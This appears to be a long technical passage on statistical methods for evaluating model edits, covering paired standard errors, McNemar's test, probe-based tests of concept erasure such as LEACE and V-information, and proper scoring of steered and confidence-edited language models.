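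After these checks, the evaluator still has to decide whether chance could explain the difference. Both models should answer the same test inputs, and the evaluator should analyze the difference in loss on each one. If d_i is the edited model's loss on input i minus the original's, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing the results this way usually reduces the standard error. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is usually large because the same inputs tend to be hard for both models.

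The scaling edit changes the Brier score of each input as follows.

| Original confidence | Outcome | Inputs | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Prediction correct | 720 | −0.0099 |
| 0.9 | Prediction wrong | 80 | +0.1658 |
| 0.6 | Prediction correct | 120 | −0.0653 |
| 0.6 | Prediction wrong | 40 + 40 | +0.1193 |

The average is 0.0079 and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the standard error with 1,000 inputs is 0.062/√1,000 = 0.0020. The increase is four standard errors above zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0040 to 0.0117.

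Now suppose the evaluator tests each model on an independent sample of 1,000 inputs. The Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.227 for the original model and 0.282 for the edited one. The standard error of the difference is √((0.227² + 0.282²)/1,000) = 0.0114, which is larger than the difference. The evaluator would need about 34,000 inputs in each sample to match the precision of the paired test.

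| Edit and score | Difference | Standard error, same inputs | Standard error, separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, Brier | 0.0079 | 0.0020 | 0.0114 |
| Scaling, log loss | 0.105 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| Clamping, Brier | 0.0144 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 |
| Clamping, log loss | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

The paired test detects all four differences. Separate samples detect only the scaling edit's effect on log loss.

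Miller also recommends scoring next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers, which removes the randomness of sampling. Miller's example uses the probability of the correct answer as the score, which is not proper and would reward the scaling edit. The Brier score and log loss remove the same randomness and are proper.

### Clusters and the bootstrap

These formulas assume independent inputs. When inputs come in groups, such as paraphrases of one question or questions about one passage, the paired standard error becomes

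SE = (1/n)·√( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ),

where d_ic is the difference on input i in group c and d̄ is the overall average. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. If the 1,000 inputs were 200 questions in five paraphrases each, and the loss changed identically for all five, the standard error for the scaling edit would rise from 0.0020 to 0.0044. The difference would then be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. On real benchmarks, Miller found that accounting for groups multiplied the standard errors of individual models' scores by 1.1 to 3.

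Averages need nothing more than this formula. The bootstrap is useful for statistics that are not simple averages, such as a median, the area under the risk-coverage curve or the difference in calibration loss:

1. Save both models' predictions on every test input.
2. Draw whole groups at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains. Keep every input in a drawn group, with both models' predictions.
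3. Compute the statistic for each model on this sample and take the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences give a 95% interval.

Drawing separate bootstrap samples for the two models would lose the benefit of pairing. The bootstrap doesn't remove bias, so an interval for expected calibration error is still biased upward in small samples. To include uncertainty from the recalibration, the evaluator should also resample the tuning inputs and refit each time.

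Mixed models are an alternative when there are many conditions. Anand fitted one to 58,464 measurements on 174 facts, with a separate baseline for each fact. The baseline accounts for facts that shift more than others under every edit, but not for facts that respond unusually to one editor, so the reported standard errors may be too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing a mixed model's standard errors with those from the grouped formula, which doesn't assume the same correlation in every group.

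An evaluator who compares many edits will find some differences by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies a correction such as Holm's to all the comparisons made, not only those the evaluator wants to report. With m comparisons, Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

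None of these intervals covers the variation from rebuilding the intervention, so the evaluator should rebuild it several times with different random seeds or training examples. Some editing methods give the same result for every seed, so Anand varied the order of the edits instead.

### McNemar's test on flips

To compare accuracy, an evaluator can count the answers that went from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c). If the underlying accuracy hasn't changed, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. This is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they only want to detect losses. In their test, 8-bit attention lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. They calculate that with 50% accuracy and 10% of answers flipping,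 treating the two sets of answers as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

Neither edit in the running example causes any flips, so b and c are both zero and McNemar's test has no data. With no flips in 1,000 independent inputs, we can only set an upper limit on the true flip rate. It is probably below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one flip more than 95% of the time.

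Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions, and for 5,604 of them the result never changed. Removing those nearly halves the number of questions to run and keeps most of the flips. But removing them would be a mistake when the aim is to measure probabilities, because an edit can change confidence most on inputs that never flip. In the running example, the 800 confident inputs account for 78% of the scaling edit's rise in Brier score.

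For scores that are not simply right or wrong, they recommend a permutation test. The usual paired version repeatedly swaps the two models' scores at random within each pair and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. They advise against counting the inputs on which each model scores better, because this ignores the size of the differences. For proper scores, it can even give the wrong answer. The scaling edit improves the Brier score on all 840 correct predictions and worsens it on only 160, so this count would strongly favor the edit.

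### Misleading averages and subsets

The scaling edit's median change in Brier score is −0.0099, an improvement, but its mean change is +0.0079, a worsening. The mean is the right summary here because a proper score only guarantees that honest forecasts are best on average.

The mean can mislead when it summarizes how far predictions moved rather than their loss. The scaling edit raises predictions that are above 0.5 and lowers those below it by the same amounts, so the average prediction stays at 0.5. Changes also partly cancelled out in Anand's pilot, where the median log-odds fell by more than twice as much as the mean. Total variation and a before-and-after scatter plot avoid this problem.

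Choosing test inputs by the model's own confidence causes a subtler problem, because an edit that changes confidence also changes which inputs are chosen. Suppose an evaluator studies only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. The original classifier makes 800 such predictions, and 90% are right. After the clamping edit, all 1,000 predictions qualify, and 84% are right. Accuracy seems to have fallen by six percentage points, although the edit changed no decisions.

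Selecting errors by confidence makes the reasoning circular when confidence is also being tested. If a researcher keeps only the errors that the edited model made with high confidence, then asks whether low confidence would have been a warning sign, the answer has to be no, because the selection removed every low-confidence error.

Selecting inputs for both models by the original model's confidence avoids this, but only if the selection ignores the labels. On the 720 inputs that the original got right with a confidence of 0.9, the scaling edit improves the Brier score from 0.0100 to 0.0001. On all 800 inputs with that confidence, it worsens the score by 0.0077. Selecting only correct answers makes a calibrated model look underconfident, so an edit that makes it overconfident appears to improve it.

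Anand kept only facts that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly, which carries some of this risk. The filter used answers given without a passage, while the tests included one, and every control used the same facts. The comparison between edits and noise is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### What to report

- The intervention's method, layer and strength, how the evaluator chose them, and the results of each rebuild.
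- The number of inputs and of independent groups in the building, tuning and test sets, with any rule for excluding inputs.
- The prompts, software, numerical precision and reasoning setting, the method of scoring answers, and the total probability on the permitted answers before and after.
- Both models' accuracy and proper scores, and the paired difference with its standard error and 95% interval.
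- The change in calibration loss and in refinement loss, the recalibration method, and both calibration curves.
- Flips in each direction, and total variation.
- The same figures for every control, and the number of comparisons made.
- For a claim of no effect, the smallest change the test could have detected. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, which a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. For the Brier score in the running example, that is 0.0055.

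## Testing whether a concept has been erased

The comparisons so far don't show whether an edit removed the information it was meant to remove. To test whether a concept has been erased, researchers usually train a probe to predict it from the edited representation h′. A probe can be no more accurate than always guessing the most common class even when h′ still contains information about the concept, yet researchers often conclude from such a result that the concept is gone.

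### A probe with majority-class accuracy

Suppose 800 of 1,000 inputs have the concept. After the edit, a probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to 500 inputs, 475 of which have the concept, and 0.65 to the other 500, 325 of which have it. Both probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the probe is calibrated. It predicts "present" for every input, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as always guessing "present" without using the representation.

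A calibrated forecast p has an average log loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.199 at p = 0.95 and 0.647 at p = 0.65, so the probe's average log loss is 0.423. The best constant forecast is the base rate, 0.8, which has a log loss of 0.500. The representation therefore still provides at least 0.077 nats (0.11 bits) of information about the concept per input. Of the 200 inputs without the concept, 175 are in the second group and 25 are in the first.

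The constant forecast has to be the base rate. A forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693, and even a useless probe could beat that just by learning that the concept is common.

Giving the two classes equal weight would also have revealed this leak. The best rule is then to predict "present" only for the first group, which is right for 59.4% of the inputs with the concept and 87.5% of those without it, an average of 73.4%. On balanced classes, a calibrated probe's predictions average 0.5, so if they vary at all, some are above 0.5 and some are below. Any information the probe has therefore raises its accuracy above 50%. Log loss also measures the amount of information, and it doesn't require balanced classes.

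### Information that a given reader can use

How much information remains depends on who is trying to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

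I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

For an erasure test, X is h′ and Y is the concept. The family V must let a predictor ignore X and make any constant forecast in V, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The probe in the example shows that the V-information is at least 0.077 nats for any family that contains it. Another probe in the family might extract more, so a single probe can prove that information remains but not that it's gone.

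Processing data can increase V-information, but it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text, though a reader can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. The layers after an edit can similarly turn information that a linear probe missed into a form the output layer can use. If the aim is to stop the model from using a concept, V should be at least as powerful as the part of the model after the edit.

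The same difference can be computed for a single input as ln(f(y | x)/f(y)), where f(y | x) is the probability the probe gives the true label and f(y) is the probability the constant forecast gives it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise V-information can be negative. In the example, an input that has the concept scores +0.17 nats if the probe gives the concept a probability of 0.95, but −0.21 if the probe gives it 0.65, because the constant forecast gives it 0.8. Only the average over the whole population estimates V-information. Averaging over only the inputs that have the concept would give 0.018 nats instead of 0.077.

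### When a probe scores worse than a constant

An estimate of V-information can be negative even though the true value cannot. The definition uses the best predictor in the family, while a real probe learns from a limited sample and may do worse than the constant forecast on new inputs. A negative estimate is usually a sign of overfitting rather than especially strong evidence of erasure.

Suppose overfitting triples the example probe's logits. Its predictions rise from 0.95 and 0.65 to 0.9999 and 0.865. Its log loss rises to 0.618, well above the constant's 0.500. The probe still separates the same two groups, and dividing its logits by 3 brings the loss back to 0.423.

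A linear probe on a representation of 768 numbers has 769 parameters. In large samples, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats to the log loss on new inputs, where n is the number of training inputs. With 5,000 training inputs, this adds about 0.077 nats in total, which would hide all the information in the example.

Scoring the probe on its own training data causes the opposite error, because the probe can then appear to extract information from noise. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the in-sample estimate and the true V-information. Their bound has one term for the complexity of the family and another equal to 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where B limits the size of the log-probabilities. It holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At 95% confidence with B = 5, the second term alone stays above 0.077 nats until n exceeds 120,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. A paired standard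 error on held-out inputs is much tighter, at 0.011 nats with 1,000 test inputs in the example.

Four precautions make a finding of "no information" more convincing:

1. Train the probe on inputs that were not used to fit the eraser, and test it on a third set.
2. Recalibrate the probe on separate inputs. Platt scaling is a good choice because a slope of zero turns a useless probe into a constant forecast.
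3. Add training data until the held-out loss stops falling, and try both a linear and a nonlinear probe.
4. Restore a small part of what the eraser removed and check that the probe detects it.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how easily it learns as well as by how well it ends up predicting. They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

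1. The sender transmits the first block of t₁ labels at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label with a predicted probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The total number of bits, called the online codelength, is the probe's log loss summed as it learns. After the first block, the probe always predicts labels it has not yet been trained on. If a simple pattern links the representation to the labels, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. Voita and Titov also used a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as those needed to send the labels, and reached the same conclusions with both codes.

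"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". As a control, it gave every distinct word a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorizing the tag for each word.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
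|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. On the real tags, layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, but the codelength was 20% longer for layer 2.

For erasure, a longer description is better, because it means the concept is harder to learn from h′. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports description length alongside the accuracy of a nonlinear probe. Its method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the distributions of the concept's classes match as closely as possible. The paper compares LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, on removing gender from representations of short biographies. Always guessing the more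 common gender would give 53.5% accuracy.

| Representation | Probe accuracy | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 193.4 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 |

The combination of LEACE and LEOPARD erased gender best as measured by probe accuracy. FaRM tied for worst of the four erasers on that measure but was the best as measured by description length.

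Description length is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the example of 1,000 inputs, a sender who knows only the base rate needs 722 bits, and one who uses the trained probe needs 610. A uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so using it as the baseline would overstate the probe's savings by the 278 bits that come from the base rate alone.

A description can also be longer than the baseline, for the same reason that a probe can score worse than a constant. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried to erase a two-valued label for dialect, used as a stand-in for race, from representations of 176,000 tweets. The two values were equally common, so a sender could transmit every label in 176 kilobits without using the representations. After erasure, the description lengths were 309 to 336 kilobits. Yet the probes were right 53.7% to 57.2% of the time, so some information remained. The excess over 176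 kilobits probably comes from overconfident errors by overfitted probes, and the differences between these description lengths are poor evidence about which eraser removed more.

### Why equal means are enough for linear guardedness

All these tests depend on finding a good probe. Linear guardedness avoids this search because it covers every linear predictor and every convex loss. *LEACE* shows that it holds exactly when the class means are equal.

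Equal means are enough when a linear predictor outputs the scores Ah + b and the loss is convex in those scores.

1. Within one class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score, by Jensen's inequality.
2. The predictor is linear, so the average score in a class with mean m is Am + b.
3. If all classes have the same mean m, this score is the same for every class. The predictor's loss is therefore at least the loss from giving every input the score Am + b, which is a constant forecast.

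Log loss alone is enough to prove the converse. With two classes, the label y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the best constant forecast is the base rate π. Adding a·h to the logit of this forecast, where a is a small weight vector, changes the loss by −a·Cov(h, y) to first order. Unless this covariance is zero, some choice of a lowers the loss. The covariance equals π(1 − π)(m₁ − m₀), so it is zero only if the class means m₁ and m₀ are equal. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes.

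The LEACE formula achieves equal means with the smallest possible change:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of h and Σ its covariance matrix. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after Σ^(−1/2) has rescaled the data. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For a two-valued concept with k = Cov(h, y), the formula simplifies to

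r(h) = h − k · (kᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(kᵀΣ⁻¹k).

For example, suppose h has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first covaries with the concept. The formula turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.5h₂, h₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which doesn't covary with the concept. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalize the means, but the mean squared change would be 1 instead of 0.75.

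The size of the edit matters when researchers erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. *LEACE* describes removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting the erasers one layer at a time because each edit changes the representations in later layers. The table gives log loss in bits per byte of text. SAL, another eraser, also achieves linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features.

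| Erased at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| (Forecast from token frequencies alone) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control barely changed the loss, so the models seem to rely on information in the erased directions. But SAL increased the loss much more than LEACE, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overstated how much part of speech matters. The LEACE figures probably overstate it too, because Pythia 6.9B ended up with a higher loss than the 2.66 of a forecast that ignores the context. Losing information can't explain that excess, which must come from later layers mishandling representations unlike those they were trained on.

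### What equal means leave open

Requiring the classes to have equal means restricts only the average of each class. Suppose half of all inputs have the concept, and a feature x takes the following values.

| | 90% of the class | 10% of the class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | −1 | +9 | 0 |
| Concept absent | +1 | −9 | 0 |

The two classes have equal means, so no linear predictor has a log loss below 0.693. Yet the rule "present if x is negative" is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression can't use this rule to lower its log loss, because its logit is linear in x and the exceptions are nine times as far from zero as the other cases, a distance that doesn't affect the rule's accuracy.

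The guarantee does not cover ranking measures either. For the score −x, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.81, so a random input with the concept scores higher than a random one without it 81% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains that AUROC compares pairs of inputs, while the guarantee covers the expected value of a convex loss. A linear probe that minimizes log loss on the data used to fit LEACE outputs a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. This follows from the LEACE formula, so it is not evidence that the concept is gone on new data.

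In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied the risk that, after a concept such as gender is erased from representations, someone could still infer it from the decisions of a classifier trained on them for another task. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if its V-information about the concept is below some small ε, where V contains the log-linear models (logistic and softmax regressions).

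If the new classifier has only two classes, its decisions provably reveal less than ε. The proof restricts V to models that output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. Applying one of these models to the decisions of a linear classifier gives another model of the same kind, so the combination can't extract more than V could extract directly.

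In the table above, ordinary logistic regression gets no information about the concept from x, but the decisions of the rule "present if x is negative" provide 0.368 nats. The theorem doesn't apply here because a two-valued model could have used the same rule on x. Erasers such as LEACE guard against ordinary log-linear models, so they don't by themselves meet the theorem's condition.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy. Suppose the concept is present in half the inputs, and no linear classifier can predict it with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. If a two-class linear classifier's rate of positive predictions differs by g between inputs with and without the concept, its output can be used to predict the concept with accuracy 1/2 + g/2. So g can be at most 2ε.

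With more than two classes, even the restricted guarantee fails. Suppose equal numbers of inputs lie at four points in the plane. Those at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, and those at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) don't. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so a log-linear model can't predict the concept at all. But a softmax classifier with one class per quadrant can identify each input's quadrant, which determines whether the input has the concept. Each boundary between two classes is linear, but together the boundaries separate the two groups, which a single line can't do. A language model's output layer is also a softmax classifier, with tens of thousands of classes, so linearity alone doesn't prevent it from using a linearly erased concept.

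Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE, an earlier linear eraser, to erase gender from BERT representations of biographies. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions then leaked very little about gender. But when the researchers trained softmax classifiers specifically to leak gender through their decisions, four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of it. A classifier trained only to predict professions might leak far less.

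Nonlinear probes can often recover a linearly erased concept directly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports tests on face images, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, in which LEACE erased one attribute of each pair. Linear probes for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 on new data.

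### Leakage within task classes

A concept can also remain detectable among inputs that share the same main-task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage. It proves that global linear erasure makes some of this leakage unavoidable if the task label and the concept are associated and the representation stays linearly useful for the task.

For example, suppose 80% of inputs with the concept are positive for the task, compared with 20% of those without it. Suppose also that after erasure, some linear score is still 1 point higher for task positives than for task negatives, both with and without the concept. That gap alone would make the average score 0.6 higher for inputs with the concept. Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have the same average score, so inputs with the concept must score 0.6 lower than others with the same task label. Someone who knows the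 task label can use this difference to detect the concept.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax was present in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The test applied LEACE to representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

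The erased representations passed two common checks. A linear probe on the fitting data necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5. On new data, the best attacker without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker with access to the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), down from 0.870 before erasure.

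Accuracy would have been of little use here. Only 170 of the 16,041 images without pneumothorax show a tube, so always answering "no tube" is right 98.9% of the time.

Most of this leakage probably came from nonlinear information, which LEACE doesn't claim to remove, rather than from the unavoidable linear kind. A logistic regression that knew the diagnosis reached only 0.606, well short of the 0.771. When the eraser was refitted on the same images the attacker saw, which removes sampling error, the logistic regression reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other.

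The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the class means within each task class instead of overall. It left conditional leakage almost unchanged on new data (0.767) but harmed the main task much less than LEACE did. The AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.865 with TC-LEACE and to 0.731 with LEACE. On the face images, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels, with only 34 images per test fold showing a tube without pneumothorax.

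A proper score can also measure conditional leakage. The evaluator fits one predictor of the concept from the task label alone and another from both the task label and h′, then compares their log losses on held-out inputs. The first predictor replaces the constant forecast as the baseline, so the comparison excludes information the task label already provides about the concept.

Stronger erasure overall doesn't solve the problem, because a representation can be fully independent of the concept and still reveal it once the task label is known. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent fair coin flips, and the erased representation h′ records only whether they match. No predictor can extract the concept from h′ alone, but h′ and the task label together determine it exactly.

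Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for this full independence. They train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept's value. Simai and colleagues prove that if both succeed perfectly, the representation reveals nothing about the concept and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the information in the input, which is false for chest tubes and pneumothorax. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealized, but found in a simulation that small violations did little harm. Training may not reach the ideal solution, so they still test the result with nonlinear probes.

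## Scoring steered, patched and knowledge-edited models

A proper scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so an evaluator has to specify the outcome first. This is easy for concept erasure, because each input either has the concept or doesn't. Researchers who steer, patch or edit a model often report a probability that doesn't forecast any outcome, such as how likely the model is to behave as they want. That probability can be useful, but it needs a different kind of measure.

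### What the probability forecasts

Suppose researchers steer a chatbot to refer users to a doctor more often. The right measure depends on the test prompt.

| Test prompt | Outcome to compare with | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam question | The correct answer | Log loss or Brier score, before and after recalibration |
| User describing symptoms | None, since the researchers simply want more referrals | Change in the log-odds or rate of referral |
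| Request for a recipe | The original model's output | Flip rate, total variation, KL divergence |
| "How sure are you of that answer?" | Whether the model's own answer was right | Brier score of the stated confidence, with accuracy |

The change in referrals is an effect size, and so is the increase that Panickssery and colleagues reported in the probability of the corrigible answer. An evaluator could label the corrigible answer "true" on every prompt and compute a log loss, but this would be misleading. The best possible forecast would be a probability of 1 on every prompt, so the loss would only be another measure of the steering's effect and could never reveal that the steering had gone too far.

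A model's token probability is a real forecast only when it is used to predict something other than the model's own next token. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.83 and the program samples from the model's probabilities, the token appears 83% of the time, so the forecast is calibrated by construction. An evaluator might instead use a multiple-choice probability of 0.83 to predict how often the model accepts correction in ordinary conversation, then count how often it does.

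Some prompts belong in two rows because the intervention targets answers that can also be marked right or wrong. When steering for truthfulness, for example, the evaluator can report both the effect size and a proper score. If the two conflict, the evaluator should use the proper score to judge whether the model became more truthful.

### Steering towards a behaviour

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for looking at probabilities when judging steering. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat with the steering vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues. With the corrigibility vector, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when a multiple-choice question asked whether it would accept a more formal tone. When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its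 tone without proper authorization.

Another vector was supposed to make the model short-sighted. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and began the answer with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model assigned "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each. It continued with "latter option", which made the steering seem to have failed, but a different random seed could easily have produced the opposite answer.

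The probability of "latter" alone would have been even more misleading than the text. It rose from 0.307 to 0.39 because steering took probability away from neutral or far-sighted words such as "option" (0.387 to 0.03) and "wait" (0.139 to less than 0.01). The log-odds of "immediate" against "latter" show the effect of steering more clearly. They started below −4, since "immediate" was not among the original model's ten most likely tokens, the last of which had a probability of 0.004. Steering raised them to about 0.

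For a broader test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts per dataset and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. They rescaled the log-likelihoods from the original and steered models, then measured how steering changed the value for each continuation. On the quarter of continuations where the original model most strongly resisted the behaviour, the short-sightedness vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of opposing continuations by 0.05 on average, and that of matching ones by 0.02. The model's preference therefore moved in the intended direction only because the opposing text lost more. Reporting only the difference between the two changes would hide the drop for matching text and make the result look like a modest success.

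They average over only the hardest cases, which are the matching continuations that were least likely under the original model and the opposing ones that were most likely. An edit that merely pulled all log-likelihoods towards their average would raise the first group and lower the second, and so would appear to promote the behaviour. Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts selected attention heads towards truthful answers, improved both sides by 0.08 on the hardest quarter, but by only 0.05 and 0.06 on the hardest three quarters. Either a real effect or this compression could explain the smaller improvement. Averaging over all the continuations would distinguish them, because compression alone would then produce no change.

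Later evaluations cover far more methods and side effects, but they don't necessarily score probabilities. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. Ten of these use a language model's ratings, exact answers, automatic checks of instruction-following, or judgements of refusals and unsafe replies. The other five use the logits of the candidate answers: MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE and two measures of social bias. They discard the size of the logits and report accuracy, bias or a task score, so an edit that doubled every answer logit would leave these five metrics unchanged. Adding log loss to the three question-answering benchmarks would require no extra runs of the model.

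The suite measures the intended effect separately from the side effects, by rating how clearly a response expresses the target concept on a scale from 0 to 2. On the larger model, the steering method A-PSR raised this rating by 1.30 points, while eleven other metrics got worse by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also causing larger average side effects.

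That average counts improvements as negative values, so a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another. This is reasonable for a measure of overall harm but not for a measure of how much the model changed. The ratings are also noisy. The suite takes its rating method from an earlier benchmark, in which the language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, about the same as the correlation between different people's ratings (0.57).

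The side effects also depended on the test prompts. Yang and colleagues used English prompts to choose each method's strength, then tested the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect mostly carried over, but for 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, steering made responses stray from the instruction more than it had in English. Testing only on prompts that resemble the tuning data can therefore underestimate steering's side effects.

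### Steering a model's stated confidence

A model's stated confidence in an answer can be scored against whether the answer is right. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how much Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct overstate their confidence. Each model answered questions from MMLU and from PopQA and NQOpen, which ask for short factual answers, then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. The researchers computed Brier scores and ECE from these stated numbers, not from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The two can differ, for example when a model states 90 but gives its answer a token probability of 0.3.

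Zhao and colleagues used logits only to find the parts of the network to edit:

1. They took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.
2. At the point where the model states its confidence, they measured the average logit of high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average logit of low ones (0 to 30).
3. They selected cases where the replacement sharply lowered this difference, and identified the ten components that contributed most to the drop.
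4. For each component, they averaged its activations with the original answer minus those with the replacement. This gave a vector for confidence.
5. While the model stated its confidence, they subtracted α times this vector, with α between 0 and 1.

The edit begins after the model has answered, so it can't change the model's accuracy. Any change in the Brier score comes from a change in the stated confidence.

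On PopQA, steering at strength α = 0.5 reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. At α = 0.8, both had risen to 0.170. In most of the six combinations of model and dataset, calibration was best at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6, but Llama's calibration on MMLU was still improving at 0.8.

Much of the improvement in the Brier score comes from lowering confidence on all questions. A useful baseline is a model that always states its own accuracy, a, as its confidence, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). Qwen's average stated confidence on PopQA was 66%, and if it was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 49 points implies an accuracy of about 17%. The same calculation gives 21% on NQOpen and 62.5% on MMLU.

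| Qwen2.5-3B | Brier score before | Best after steering | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering scores only slightly better than the constant on the first two datasets and worse on MMLU, so the steered model's confidence, at least as stated, is a poor guide to which answers are right. At α = 0.8 on PopQA, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. Both scores equal the model's accuracy when it always states a confidence of 0, so steering had probably gone too far and pushed Qwen's stated confidence close to 0 on every question.

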